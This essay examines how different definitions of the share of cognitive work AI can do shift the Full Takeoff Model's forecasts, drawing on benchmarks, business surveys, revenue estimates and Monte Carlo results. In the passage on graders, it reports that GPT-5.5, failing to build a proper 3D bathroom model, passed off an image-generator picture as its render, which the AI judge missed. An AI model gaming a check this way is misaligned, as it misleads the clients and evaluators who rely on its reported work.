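Nobody knows the true figure, and estimates depend heavily on which projects are tested. Opus 5.5 scores 73.5 percent on APEX-Agents, which consists of tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take people several hours. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists the highest score as 75.5 percent, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different grading may explain part of the gap between these scores and those on the Remote Labor Index, but current AI is also much better at documents and spreadsheets than at animation and 3D design. Most other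 work has no test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* indexes 29 tests, which together cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in the O*NET database, or about 5 percent.

Davidson also requires automation to be profitable. The freelance projects were worth about $580 each on average, and the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each attempt. Since 15.8 percent of attempts succeeded, a client who tried every project could pay up to about $950 per success. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3 percent, the cost falls to at most $363, less than the professional's fee. The client still has to spend time checking which results are good enough.

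### Do weights change the answer?

Weighting the projects in the Remote Labor Index by the hours they take would probably leave AI's score about the same or raise it slightly. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long professionals had needed, AI's success rate was flat or slightly higher for the longer ones. Weighting by fees should give a similar result if fees roughly follow hours.

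Weights matter much more in surveys of businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, found that 18 percent of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure to 32 percent, because large firms are more likely to use AI. These figures are based on firms and employees rather than tasks and wages, but weighting would also raise an automation share if AI could do a few tasks that employ many people.

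Data on how people use AI show a smaller effect in the same direction. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations with Claude to occupations and compared how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes. A typical conversation in the best-paid third used about twice as many tokens as one in the lowest-paid third. Counting tokens instead of conversations therefore gives well-paid work more weight, although higher pay doesn't always go with more tokens. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only a twentieth as many tokens.

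None of this evidence directly compares a count of automated tasks with the wages paid for them. The two measures could nearly agree, as on the Remote Labor Index, or differ by a factor close to 1.8, as in the survey of firms.

### Partial credit and the choice of grader

Estimates differ most depending on whether they give partial credit. Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the requirements on tasks from Epoch AI's staff but finished none of the tasks to the standard for employees.

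How people use an AI product also affects whether a task is partly or fully automated. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a product that lets Claude work for long periods without help, the median session takes one prompt. The requests are similar, but a binary rule based on observed use would count only the Claude Code session as automation. Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averages 0.37 points higher than chat. About two thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more of the same tasks, not from using Claude Code for other tasks.

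The grader can matter as much as the rule. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its results for four older models matched the human evaluators' combined score of 3.3 percent. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and deliver realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was misshapen, so it made a convincing picture with an image generator instead. Only someone who opened the 3D file would notice, and the AI judge often couldn't use professional software well enough to do that. The AI judge's ratings would have put AI just below 20 percent in mid-2026, when human evaluators found a share less than half as large.

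### Possible and profitable

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures the percentage of each occupation's wage value that comes from skills AI systems can perform. It uses a simulation of 151 million US workers in 923 occupations and more than 32,000 skills, and does not test finished work. In October 2025, skills that AI could perform accounted for 11.7 percent of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year.

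Project Iceberg's index measures the overlap between what AI can do and the skills used in a job. Fortune (2025) reported the result as work that AI could do at a competitive cost, but the project's FAQ explains that the index leaves out economic incentives, regulation and employers' decisions to adopt AI. Such an exposure score is not a share of tasks automated, because AI may have a skill without being able to finish any task that requires it.

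The index also comes with a second figure, 2.2 percent, which measures the exposure of technology jobs, where adoption has been most visible. TechInformed describes it as the wage value currently affected by visible technology adoption, which is easy to mistake for a measure of AI in use. The difference between 2.2 and 11.7 percent is the share of exposed work outside the technology industry, so it can't be used to estimate how far AI's use lags behind its ability.

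Older research on computer vision more directly compares what AI can automate with what is profitable to automate. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg and colleagues estimated what it would cost US firms to build and run AI systems for tasks such as inspecting goods by eye. At the prices of the time, firms could profitably automate work that accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for these tasks. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu multiplied this share by the roughly 20 percent of tasks in the US economy that he counted as exposed to AI, and concluded that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years.

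That ratio is probably too low for 2026, because much of the cost in the vision study came from building a separate system for each employer, and one general model can now do many kinds of work for many customers. Still, the study shows that the share of work AI is able to do can be four times the share that is worth paying to automate.

Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the share of tasks Anthropic sees people doing with Claude, but lower than the share language models could do in theory. Over a third of the users expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year.

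These users aren't typical, since about 30 percent of them work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US employees. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. The experienced workers may know about parts of the job that beginners haven't encountered. If so, their lower estimate is the better one.

### AI in use

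Official surveys measure how many firms use AI, and a firm can use AI while automating very little of its work. A firm where AI drafts one email a week counts the same as a firm where AI does half of the work. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

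A change of definition caused part of the apparent growth in the share of firms using AI. The survey question used to cover AI in producing goods or services, but since November 2025 it has covered AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9 percent of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the old wording. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that adoption grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. At that pace, the old wording would have given about 12 percent at the end of the year. The new wording gave 18 percent, so the change probably added about 6 percentage points.

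These surveys don't measure the automation share, but they limit how high it could be. If the employment-weighted figure has grown in step with the plain count, it has risen from 32 percent to about 37 percent. To do 20 percent of all cognitive work, AI would then have to do 54 percent of the work at firms that use it. This assumes that firms know whether their employees use AI. In a survey of individuals that Allen also cites, about 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025, so AI would have to do about half of those people's work.

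AI is very unlikely to have passed 20 percent. If it does 5 percent of the cognitive work at firms that use it, which is only a guess, it does a little under 2 percent across the whole economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the US economy, and as of May 2026 seven of them gave no evidence that it was. If AI were doing 20 percent of all cognitive work, one would expect more evidence than that.

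### Revenue as a gauge

Davidson estimated the automation share in 2023 from AI companies' revenue. They were earning between $10 billion and $100 billion a year, which is 0.02 to 0.2 percent of the roughly $50 trillion people earn in wages worldwide. He concluded that AI could do less than 1 percent of tasks, and 1 percent became the limit in the FTM's filter.

The same calculation for 2026 depends on what counts as AI revenue and on the price of AI work. AI companies spend part of their income on chips and rented data centres, so adding those sales to what customers pay for AI would count some dollars twice. Davidson's weights measure what people earned for a task, but customers pay AI companies less than that, or they would have little reason to switch. On the Remote Labor Index, the spending limit for Fable 5 was about a quarter of the average value of a project. The table shows the implied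 automation share for several totals and prices.

| AI revenue per year | AI costs as much as people | AI costs a quarter as much | AI costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2% |
| $500 billion | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 8% | 20% |

Without a discount, a 20 percent share would require $10 trillion a year in revenue, about as much as all the wages in Project Iceberg's model of the United States. At a quarter of the price, it would still require $2.5 trillion a year.

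Some AI revenue doesn't come from automating paid work. In Anthropic's data, about 35 percent of chats on weekdays and almost half at weekends are personal, such as requests for recipes. Other customers pay for help with tasks they still do themselves. Counting this revenue makes the automation share look higher than it is, but low prices make it look lower and probably have the larger effect. Even if half of all revenue came from personal use and assistance, a price of a quarter of the human wage for the same work would more than offset that.

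More basically, revenue measures what AI is used for, while the filter limits what AI could do at the start of the simulation. If companies are slow to adopt AI, the filter rejects some simulations in which AI is already fairly capable. For a given requirement for full automation, these simulations have a wide effective FLOP gap. Using revenue therefore biases the curve toward a narrow gap, a late 20 percent date and a short takeoff.

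In the earlier filter example, where full automation requires 1e30 effective FLOP, a limit of 1 percent allowed gaps of up to 3.7 OOMs. If AI could do 10 percent of tasks but revenue suggested 1 percent, the right limit would allow gaps of up to 4.5 OOMs. At 0.5 OOM a year, the extra 0.8 OOM would add about a year and a half to the longest takeoffs.

The bias was probably small in 2023, when AI could complete few tasks on its own. It would be much larger for anyone who set the filter from revenue in 2026, because AI's abilities have improved quickly in the past year.

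### From percentage points to years

The FTM's curve converts these disagreements into effective compute. Take the survey of firms, where a plain count gives 18 percent and weighting by employment gives 32 percent. On the curve, 18 percent lies 7.3 steps below full automation and 32 percent lies 5.8 steps below. Each step is 4/7 of an OOM in the best-guess scenario, so the difference is

(7.3 − 5.8) × 4/7 = 0.86 OOM

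At Davidson's early growth rate of 0.7 OOM a year, AI takes 1.2 years to go from 18 to 32 percent. Two people who both trust the curve, but put the same AI at 18 and 32 percent, would therefore disagree by 1.2 years about how long AI still has to go.

The next table does the same for the other pairs. The firms' figures are rates of use, not automation shares, so that row only illustrates how much changing the weights could matter.

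| Comparison | Lower figure | Higher figure | Difference in OOMs | Years at 0.7 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI, counted or weighted by employment | 18% | 32% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 on freelance projects, human or AI judge | 6.3% | 17.9% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Acemoglu's estimate, profitable or exposed tasks | 4.6% | 20% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, freelance projects or APEX-Agents | 21.3% | 73.5% | 2.7 | 3.9 |
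| Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks, finished or partial credit | 0% | 82% | 5.2 | 7.4 |

Percentage points are a poor measure of years because the curve gets steeper as the share rises. Ten points correspond to 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below the 10 percent mark but less than half an OOM above 50 percent. Small differences between definitions therefore matter most while the share is low.

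These conversions are rough. They scale with the effective FLOP gap, which Davidson thought could be from about 1 to 8 OOMs, so each difference could be between a quarter and twice as large. If effective compute keeps growing by 10.7 times a year (1.03 OOMs), the times fall by about a third. With both ranges combined, the 1.2 years in the first row could be from about 2 months to almost two and a half years.

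The Remote Labor Index gives some reason to prefer the shorter times. The top score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in just over a year. On the best-guess curve, that rise takes 2.9 OOMs of effective compute, but at the recent growth rate developers would have added only about 1.1 in that time. A gap of about 1.4 OOMs would fit the scores better than a gap of 4.

That estimate is too low for cognitive work as a whole, because freelance projects are only one kind of work and the last tasks in the whole economy are probably much harder than the last freelance project. Some of the improvement since October 2025 also came from better testing and would have happened with the same models. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving models a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI to criticise their work before they submitted it.

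### Past, near or distant?

AI has already passed 20 percent when measured on whole freelance projects. It has also passed 20 percent on office tasks if partial credit counts, although such a checklist score is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over.

By Davidson's own definition, AI probably reaches 20 percent between mid-2026 and early 2028, more than ten years before his best guess of 2039. If between a quarter and three quarters of cognitive work resembles the freelance projects, and AI can do none of the rest, AI's share is between 10 and 31 percent. The lower end is plausible because Davidson counts the second-by-second decisions of cooks and plumbers, which current AI seldom makes. The higher end is plausible because he counts small steps separately, and AI can often do many of the steps in a project that it fails to finish. Starting from 10 percent, AI would reach 20 percent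 after another 0.86 OOM, which would take between 10 and 15 months at the two growth rates.

AI will reach 20 percent later if the share is counted in whole jobs. In the earlier example with ten independent subtasks per job, AI can do 20 percent of jobs only 3.3 OOMs after it can do 20 percent of subtasks, and that increase takes three to five years. The wait will be shorter if the gap between subtasks and jobs is as narrow as the freelance scores suggest.

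The 20 percent date is also distant if the definition counts only AI in use. The share would have to double every year from a little under 2 percent in late 2026 to reach 20 percent in 2030. Unlike the other dates, this one also depends on how quickly firms hand work over to AI.

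## How large is this effect next to the model's other uncertainties?

The FTM's predictions vary by years, and sometimes decades, even under a single definition, because nobody knows the right values for its inputs. Some changes of definition affect takeoff time about as much as the most uncertain inputs do, but the inputs usually have a far larger effect on the date of full automation.

### A common unit

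We can compare the two kinds of uncertainty by measuring both in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Davidson's average growth rate without help from AI is 0.5 OOM a year. At that rate, a definition that moves the 20 percent mark by one OOM changes takeoff time by two years. In his best-guess simulation, AI speeds up research and 4 OOMs take 5 years, so the same move changes takeoff time by only 1.25 years.

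The table applies both rates to shifts on the best-guess curve from earlier sections.

| Change of definition | Shift of the 20 percent mark | Years at 0.5 OOM a year | Years at 0.8 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in 2000 instead of 2020 | 0.14 OOM earlier | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pay instead of hours | 0.33 OOM earlier | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Partial credit, if tasks take 1 OOM to become doable | 0.55 OOM earlier | 1.1 | 0.7 |
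| Partial credit, if tasks take 2 OOMs | 1.1 OOMs earlier | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Current pay instead of 2020 pay | 2.7 OOMs later | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Whole jobs instead of small subtasks | 3.3 OOMs later | 6.6 | 4.1 |

The last two rows rest on the strong assumptions that AI does 100 times as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining one, and that every job has ten independent subtasks. The table has no row for the definition that counts only AI in use, because adoption delays last the same number of years however fast effective compute grows.

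### The spread under one definition

For the Monte Carlo analysis, Davidson chose a best guess for each input, a value that makes takeoff slower and a value that makes it faster. Half of the random draws fall on each side of the best guess. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page on the model's website, gives the results of the 10,000 simulations:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
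| 20 percent date | 2027.7 | 2038.3 | 2088.2 |
| Full automation | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later |
| Takeoff time | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |

Full automation arrives before 2100 in 89 percent of the simulations, and the takeoff times cover only those.

A definition that moves the 20 percent mark by 1.1 orders of magnitude changes takeoff time by about 1.4 years. That is nearly half the median takeoff time, but only an eighth of the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The 20 percent date moves by the same 1.4 years, which is very small compared with its range of 60 years.

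The shift in years will differ between simulations. Counting whole jobs leaves about a sixth of the effective FLOP gap still to cross, however wide the gap is. If effective compute grew steadily, every takeoff would be about a sixth as long, so the median would fall from 2.9 years to 0.5 and the 90th percentile from 12.5 to 2.1. Uncertainty in the inputs still has a larger effect, since the 90th percentile is 16 times the 10th, while the change in definition shortens takeoff by a factor of about six.

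Subtracting the table's median date for 20 percent automation from its median date for full automation gives five years, but the median takeoff time is 2.9 years. That two-year error is larger than most of the definitions would cause. The two figures differ because the simulation with the middle 20 percent date isn't the one with the middle takeoff time, and a few takeoffs are far longer than the rest. Averages don't produce this error, because the average takeoff time and the difference between the average dates are both about five years.

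The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports different medians, 2045 and 3.6 years, apparently from another version of the analysis. The 0.7-year difference in takeoff time is as large as the effect of partial credit when tasks take 1 OOM to become doable.

Davidson thinks he made the inputs too strongly correlated, which exaggerates the extremes. But no draw can fall outside the limits he chose, which understates them.

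### Which inputs matter most?

Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value while holding the others fixed. He lists seven, starting with the most important for takeoff time. The last column, added here, shows how the definition of automation share could affect each one.

| Rank | Input | Possible effect of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effective compute needed for full automation | Which tasks count, and how well AI must do them |
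| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | Where the 20 percent mark lies |
| 3 | How much faster research goes when research effort doubles | None |
| 4 | Returns to software research | None |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | How much weight each research task gets |
| 6 | How strongly the remaining tasks hold back research | How finely the list divides the work |
| 7 | How far longer running time can replace training | How much running time AI may use on a task |

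The requirement for full automation affects takeoff time partly through the gap, because a low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. A low requirement also means that takeoff starts while developers can still greatly raise the fraction of the world's chips used in their largest training run.

Davidson repeated the Monte Carlo analysis with a median training requirement of about 1e31 effective FLOP instead of 1e36. The median date of full automation moved almost ten years earlier, from 2043.3 to 2033.7, but median takeoff time fell only from 2.9 years to 1.7. Changing the definition so that the 20 percent mark moves by one order of magnitude affects takeoff time about as much as lowering the training requirement by five, though it doesn't change the date of full automation.

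### When people disagree about which gap they mean

The definition of automation share affects predictions largely through the effective FLOP gap, but estimates of that gap don't always measure the same distance. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer calls the gap probably the model's most important input and describes it as the distance between the easiest economically useful task for AI and the hardest. Davidson measures it from the 20 percent mark. On the FTM's curve, the distance from the first task to the last is one and a half times the distance from 20 to 100 percent. Two people who agree about every task could therefore report gaps of 6 and 4 OOMs. At 0.5 OOM a year, this difference would look like a four-year disagreement about takeoff.

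The reviewer also objects to how Davidson combines his evidence. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, the reviewer treats the 2 OOMs suggested by brain size as only a lower limit, and argues that if another source gives a higher one, Davidson should use that instead of averaging the two. On this view, the gap may be wider than 4 OOMs and takeoff slower than the FTM predicts.

Another piece of evidence depends on what counts as a task. Some training gives AI feedback after a few seconds of work, and some only after months. About 5 OOMs separate ten seconds from a month, so Davidson reasons that the gap would exceed 5 OOMs if quick feedback were enough for the first 20 percent of tasks but the rest needed feedback after long delays. This argument fits a task list that includes running a project for a month. It fits less well if every task is a small step, though someone still has to coordinate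 the steps.

A simple calculation shows how much of a spread a mixture of definitions could cause. Suppose half of a group of experts have one definition in mind and estimate a gap of 3 OOMs on average, while the other half have another and estimate 5. Within each half, the standard deviation is 1.5 OOMs. For the whole group,

variance = 1.5² + 1² = 3.25

so the standard deviation is 1.8 OOMs. The mixture of definitions accounts for 31 percent of the variance, but someone who pooled the answers would attribute all of it to ignorance about AI. Agreeing on a definition would reduce the standard deviation only from 1.8 to 1.5. Real uncertainty would remain the larger part, as it probably does for the FTM's own range of 1 to 8 OOMs.

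### Which tasks form the total?

An automation share also needs a total. The FTM reports takeoff separately for cognitive tasks in the general economy and for tasks in hardware and software research, and *Monte Carlo analysis* gives these results:

| Tasks | Median 20 percent date | Median date of full automation | Takeoff time, 10th percentile | Takeoff time, median | Takeoff time, 90th percentile |
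|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General economy | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| AI research | 2036.7 | 2042.9 | 1.6 years | 4.3 years | 14.6 years |

Takeoff is longer for research, even though the model assumes that research is easier to automate, because the research takeoff starts earlier, when AI is only beginning to speed up its own development. Davidson reports that in many simulations AI has already automated most research tasks by the time it can do 20 percent of tasks in the economy. The economy's takeoff therefore leaves out the slow early years.

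Near full automation, progress is so fast that a lower compute requirement saves little time. AI reaches 20 percent of research tasks 1.6 years before it reaches 20 percent of the economy's tasks, but it reaches 100 percent of research tasks only 0.4 years before it reaches 100 percent of the economy's. If the gap in effective compute between the two sets of tasks were the same at both points, effective compute would have to grow about four times as fast near 100 percent as near 20 percent.

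The choice between these totals changes the median by 1.4 years. It doubles takeoff time at the 10th percentile but adds only 17 percent at the 90th.

Changing which work counts toward the total, unlike changing the weights, can move the compute thresholds for both 20 percent and full automation. Suppose office work makes up half of all cognitive work by pay, and AI learns to do all of it before anything else. A forecaster who counts only office work would put 20 percent automation at 10^31.1 effective FLOP and full automation at 10^33.7, a gap of 2.6 OOMs instead of 4. If effective compute grew by 0.5 OOM a year, takeoff would last about 5 years instead of 8 and end more than four years earlier.

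Adding physical labour to the total might make takeoff last much longer. If physical labour accounted for a fifth of the pay in the total and AI could do none of it, AI would need to do 25 percent of cognitive tasks to reach 20 percent of the total, which takes only 0.3 OOM more. But the share would later stall at 80 percent until robots could do the physical work.

### Other measures of takeoff

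The same simulations also give takeoff times measured from starting points other than 20 percent. In the table, "powerful sub-AGI" is the model's name for a milestone before AGI, and "AGI" means AI that can perform every cognitive task.

| Measure | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| From powerful sub-AGI to AGI | 0.4 years | 2.4 years | 10.9 years |
| AI raises cognitive output from 2 times to 10 times | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 8.6 years |
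| Growth of world output rises from 5 to 20 percent a year | 0.7 years | 2.4 years | 12.2 years |

For the second measure, the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests expressing the combined output of people and AI as the number of remote workers who would have added the same value. One advantage is that this avoids dividing credit between people and AI, which depend on each other's work.

The medians range from 2.1 to 4.3 years, a factor of two, when the two measures based on 20 percent are included. For any one measure, the 90th percentile is 9 to 27 times the 10th. So among the measures Davidson chose, the inputs affect the result much more than the choice of measure does. But all the medians come from the same simulated acceleration, so their similarity doesn't independently confirm a short takeoff.

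The gap between when AI can perform every task and when there is enough AI to automate every task is even smaller. The median dates are 2043.2 and 2043.3. At the 10th percentile, where AI arrives early and chips are scarcer, the dates are half a year apart.

### Changing one input at a time

The ranking of inputs comes from changing one input at a time and keeping the rest at their default values. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The reviewer warns that it can mislead, because an input may matter more or less when the others take different values.

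Suppose a definition moves the 20 percent mark by 1 OOM, and effective compute grows by 0.2, 0.5 or 1.25 OOMs a year with equal probability. Takeoff time then changes by 5, 2 or 0.8 years. The average change is 2.6 years, compared with 2 years if only the middle growth rate is used.

The reviewer suggests averaging the effect of each input over all values of the others, and doing the same for pairs of inputs. This would estimate each input's own effect. The reviewer also suggests calculating how strongly each input correlates with the results across the Monte Carlo simulations. These correlations don't isolate that effect, because inputs tend to move together in the simulations. For instance, a high requirement for full automation usually comes with a wide gap. If takeoff is also long in those cases, we can't tell from the correlation how much is due to the requirement and how much to the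 gap.

Davidson's analyses vary the inputs but keep the definition fixed. A proper test of definitions would change all of the following together:

- the effective compute needed for 20 percent and for full automation
- the curve below 20 percent, which the FTM normally derives from the gap
- the wake-up threshold and the limits in the filter, converted to the new definition
- the weights of research tasks, and how much easier they are to automate
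- the strength of bottlenecks, if the new list divides work into larger or smaller tasks.

It would then run the Monte Carlo analysis for each definition with the same random draws, so that sampling differences weren't mistaken for an effect of the definition. It would also record both the old and new milestones in every simulation, to separate the effect of relabelling milestones from changes in the simulated history.

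### Uncertainty outside the simulations

Some uncertainties concern the model's structure, so changing its inputs cannot capture them. *Takeoff speeds report* gives a probability of about 6 percent that AI makes a sudden jump around human ability, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Mostly for this reason, Davidson adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. He also expects delays that the model leaves out. His own estimates of takeoff length are 0.3 years at the 10th percentile, 3 at the median and 20 at the 90th, a considerably wider range than the FTM's.

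The reviewer questions the formula for effective compute itself. The FTM assumes that a better algorithm improves small and large training runs by the same factor. But in a comparison of two neural network designs, the newer design's advantage grew with the size of the run. The reviewer calculates that if that pattern continued from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP, the FTM would underestimate the gain from one such design change by a factor of about 150, or 2.2 OOMs. Three such changes would bring the underestimate to 6.5 OOMs, twice the largest shift from any definition in the first table.

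### Can anyone measure the share?

An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* considers the objection that nobody will be able to measure what percentage of cognitive tasks AI could perform. Davidson agrees that precise claims will be very hard to evaluate but doesn't think this makes the share meaningless. In principle, one could go through the tasks people do and ask whether AI could do each with limited adaptation. Economists have attempted similar measurements. The work would involve many arbitrary judgements but could still support rough conclusions.

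The earlier estimate from the 2026 evidence, that AI can do between 10 and 31 percent of cognitive work, spans 1.5 orders of magnitude on the best-guess curve, or three years at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Even with that much uncertainty, the original forecast of 20 percent in about 2039 was probably much too late.

Davidson also says that sceptics who reject such measurements altogether can treat the share as "some arbitrary one-dimensional scale" on which AI improves from its present level to full automation. He considers this the best way he knows to model continuous improvement, even if the percentages correspond poorly to anything real.

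That reply concedes too much, because if the scale were arbitrary, changing it would change the predicted length of takeoff even though nothing about AI was different. The square of the share would serve as well as the share itself, since it also runs from 0 to 100 percent and puts AI systems in the same order. Twenty percent on the squared scale is 45 percent on the original one, which AI reaches 1.4 OOMs after it reaches 20 percent. At 0.5 OOM a year, takeoff would last about 5 years instead of 8. With the square root of the share, 20 percent would correspond to 4 percent on the original scale, and takeoff would last 11 years.

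If the percentages didn't measure actual work, the FTM's production functions and wake-up threshold wouldn't make sense, so its calculation of when full automation happens would be unjustified. Full automation itself would still be meaningful, because people could still observe whether AI does everything they do.

The reviewer wants the model to make surprising predictions that people could test by about 2027. The date of 20 percent automation could be one of them if forecasters agreed in advance which tasks to examine, how to weight them and what counts as success. If the scale is arbitrary, 20 percent doesn't correspond to anything observable, so no evidence could show that the predicted year was wrong.
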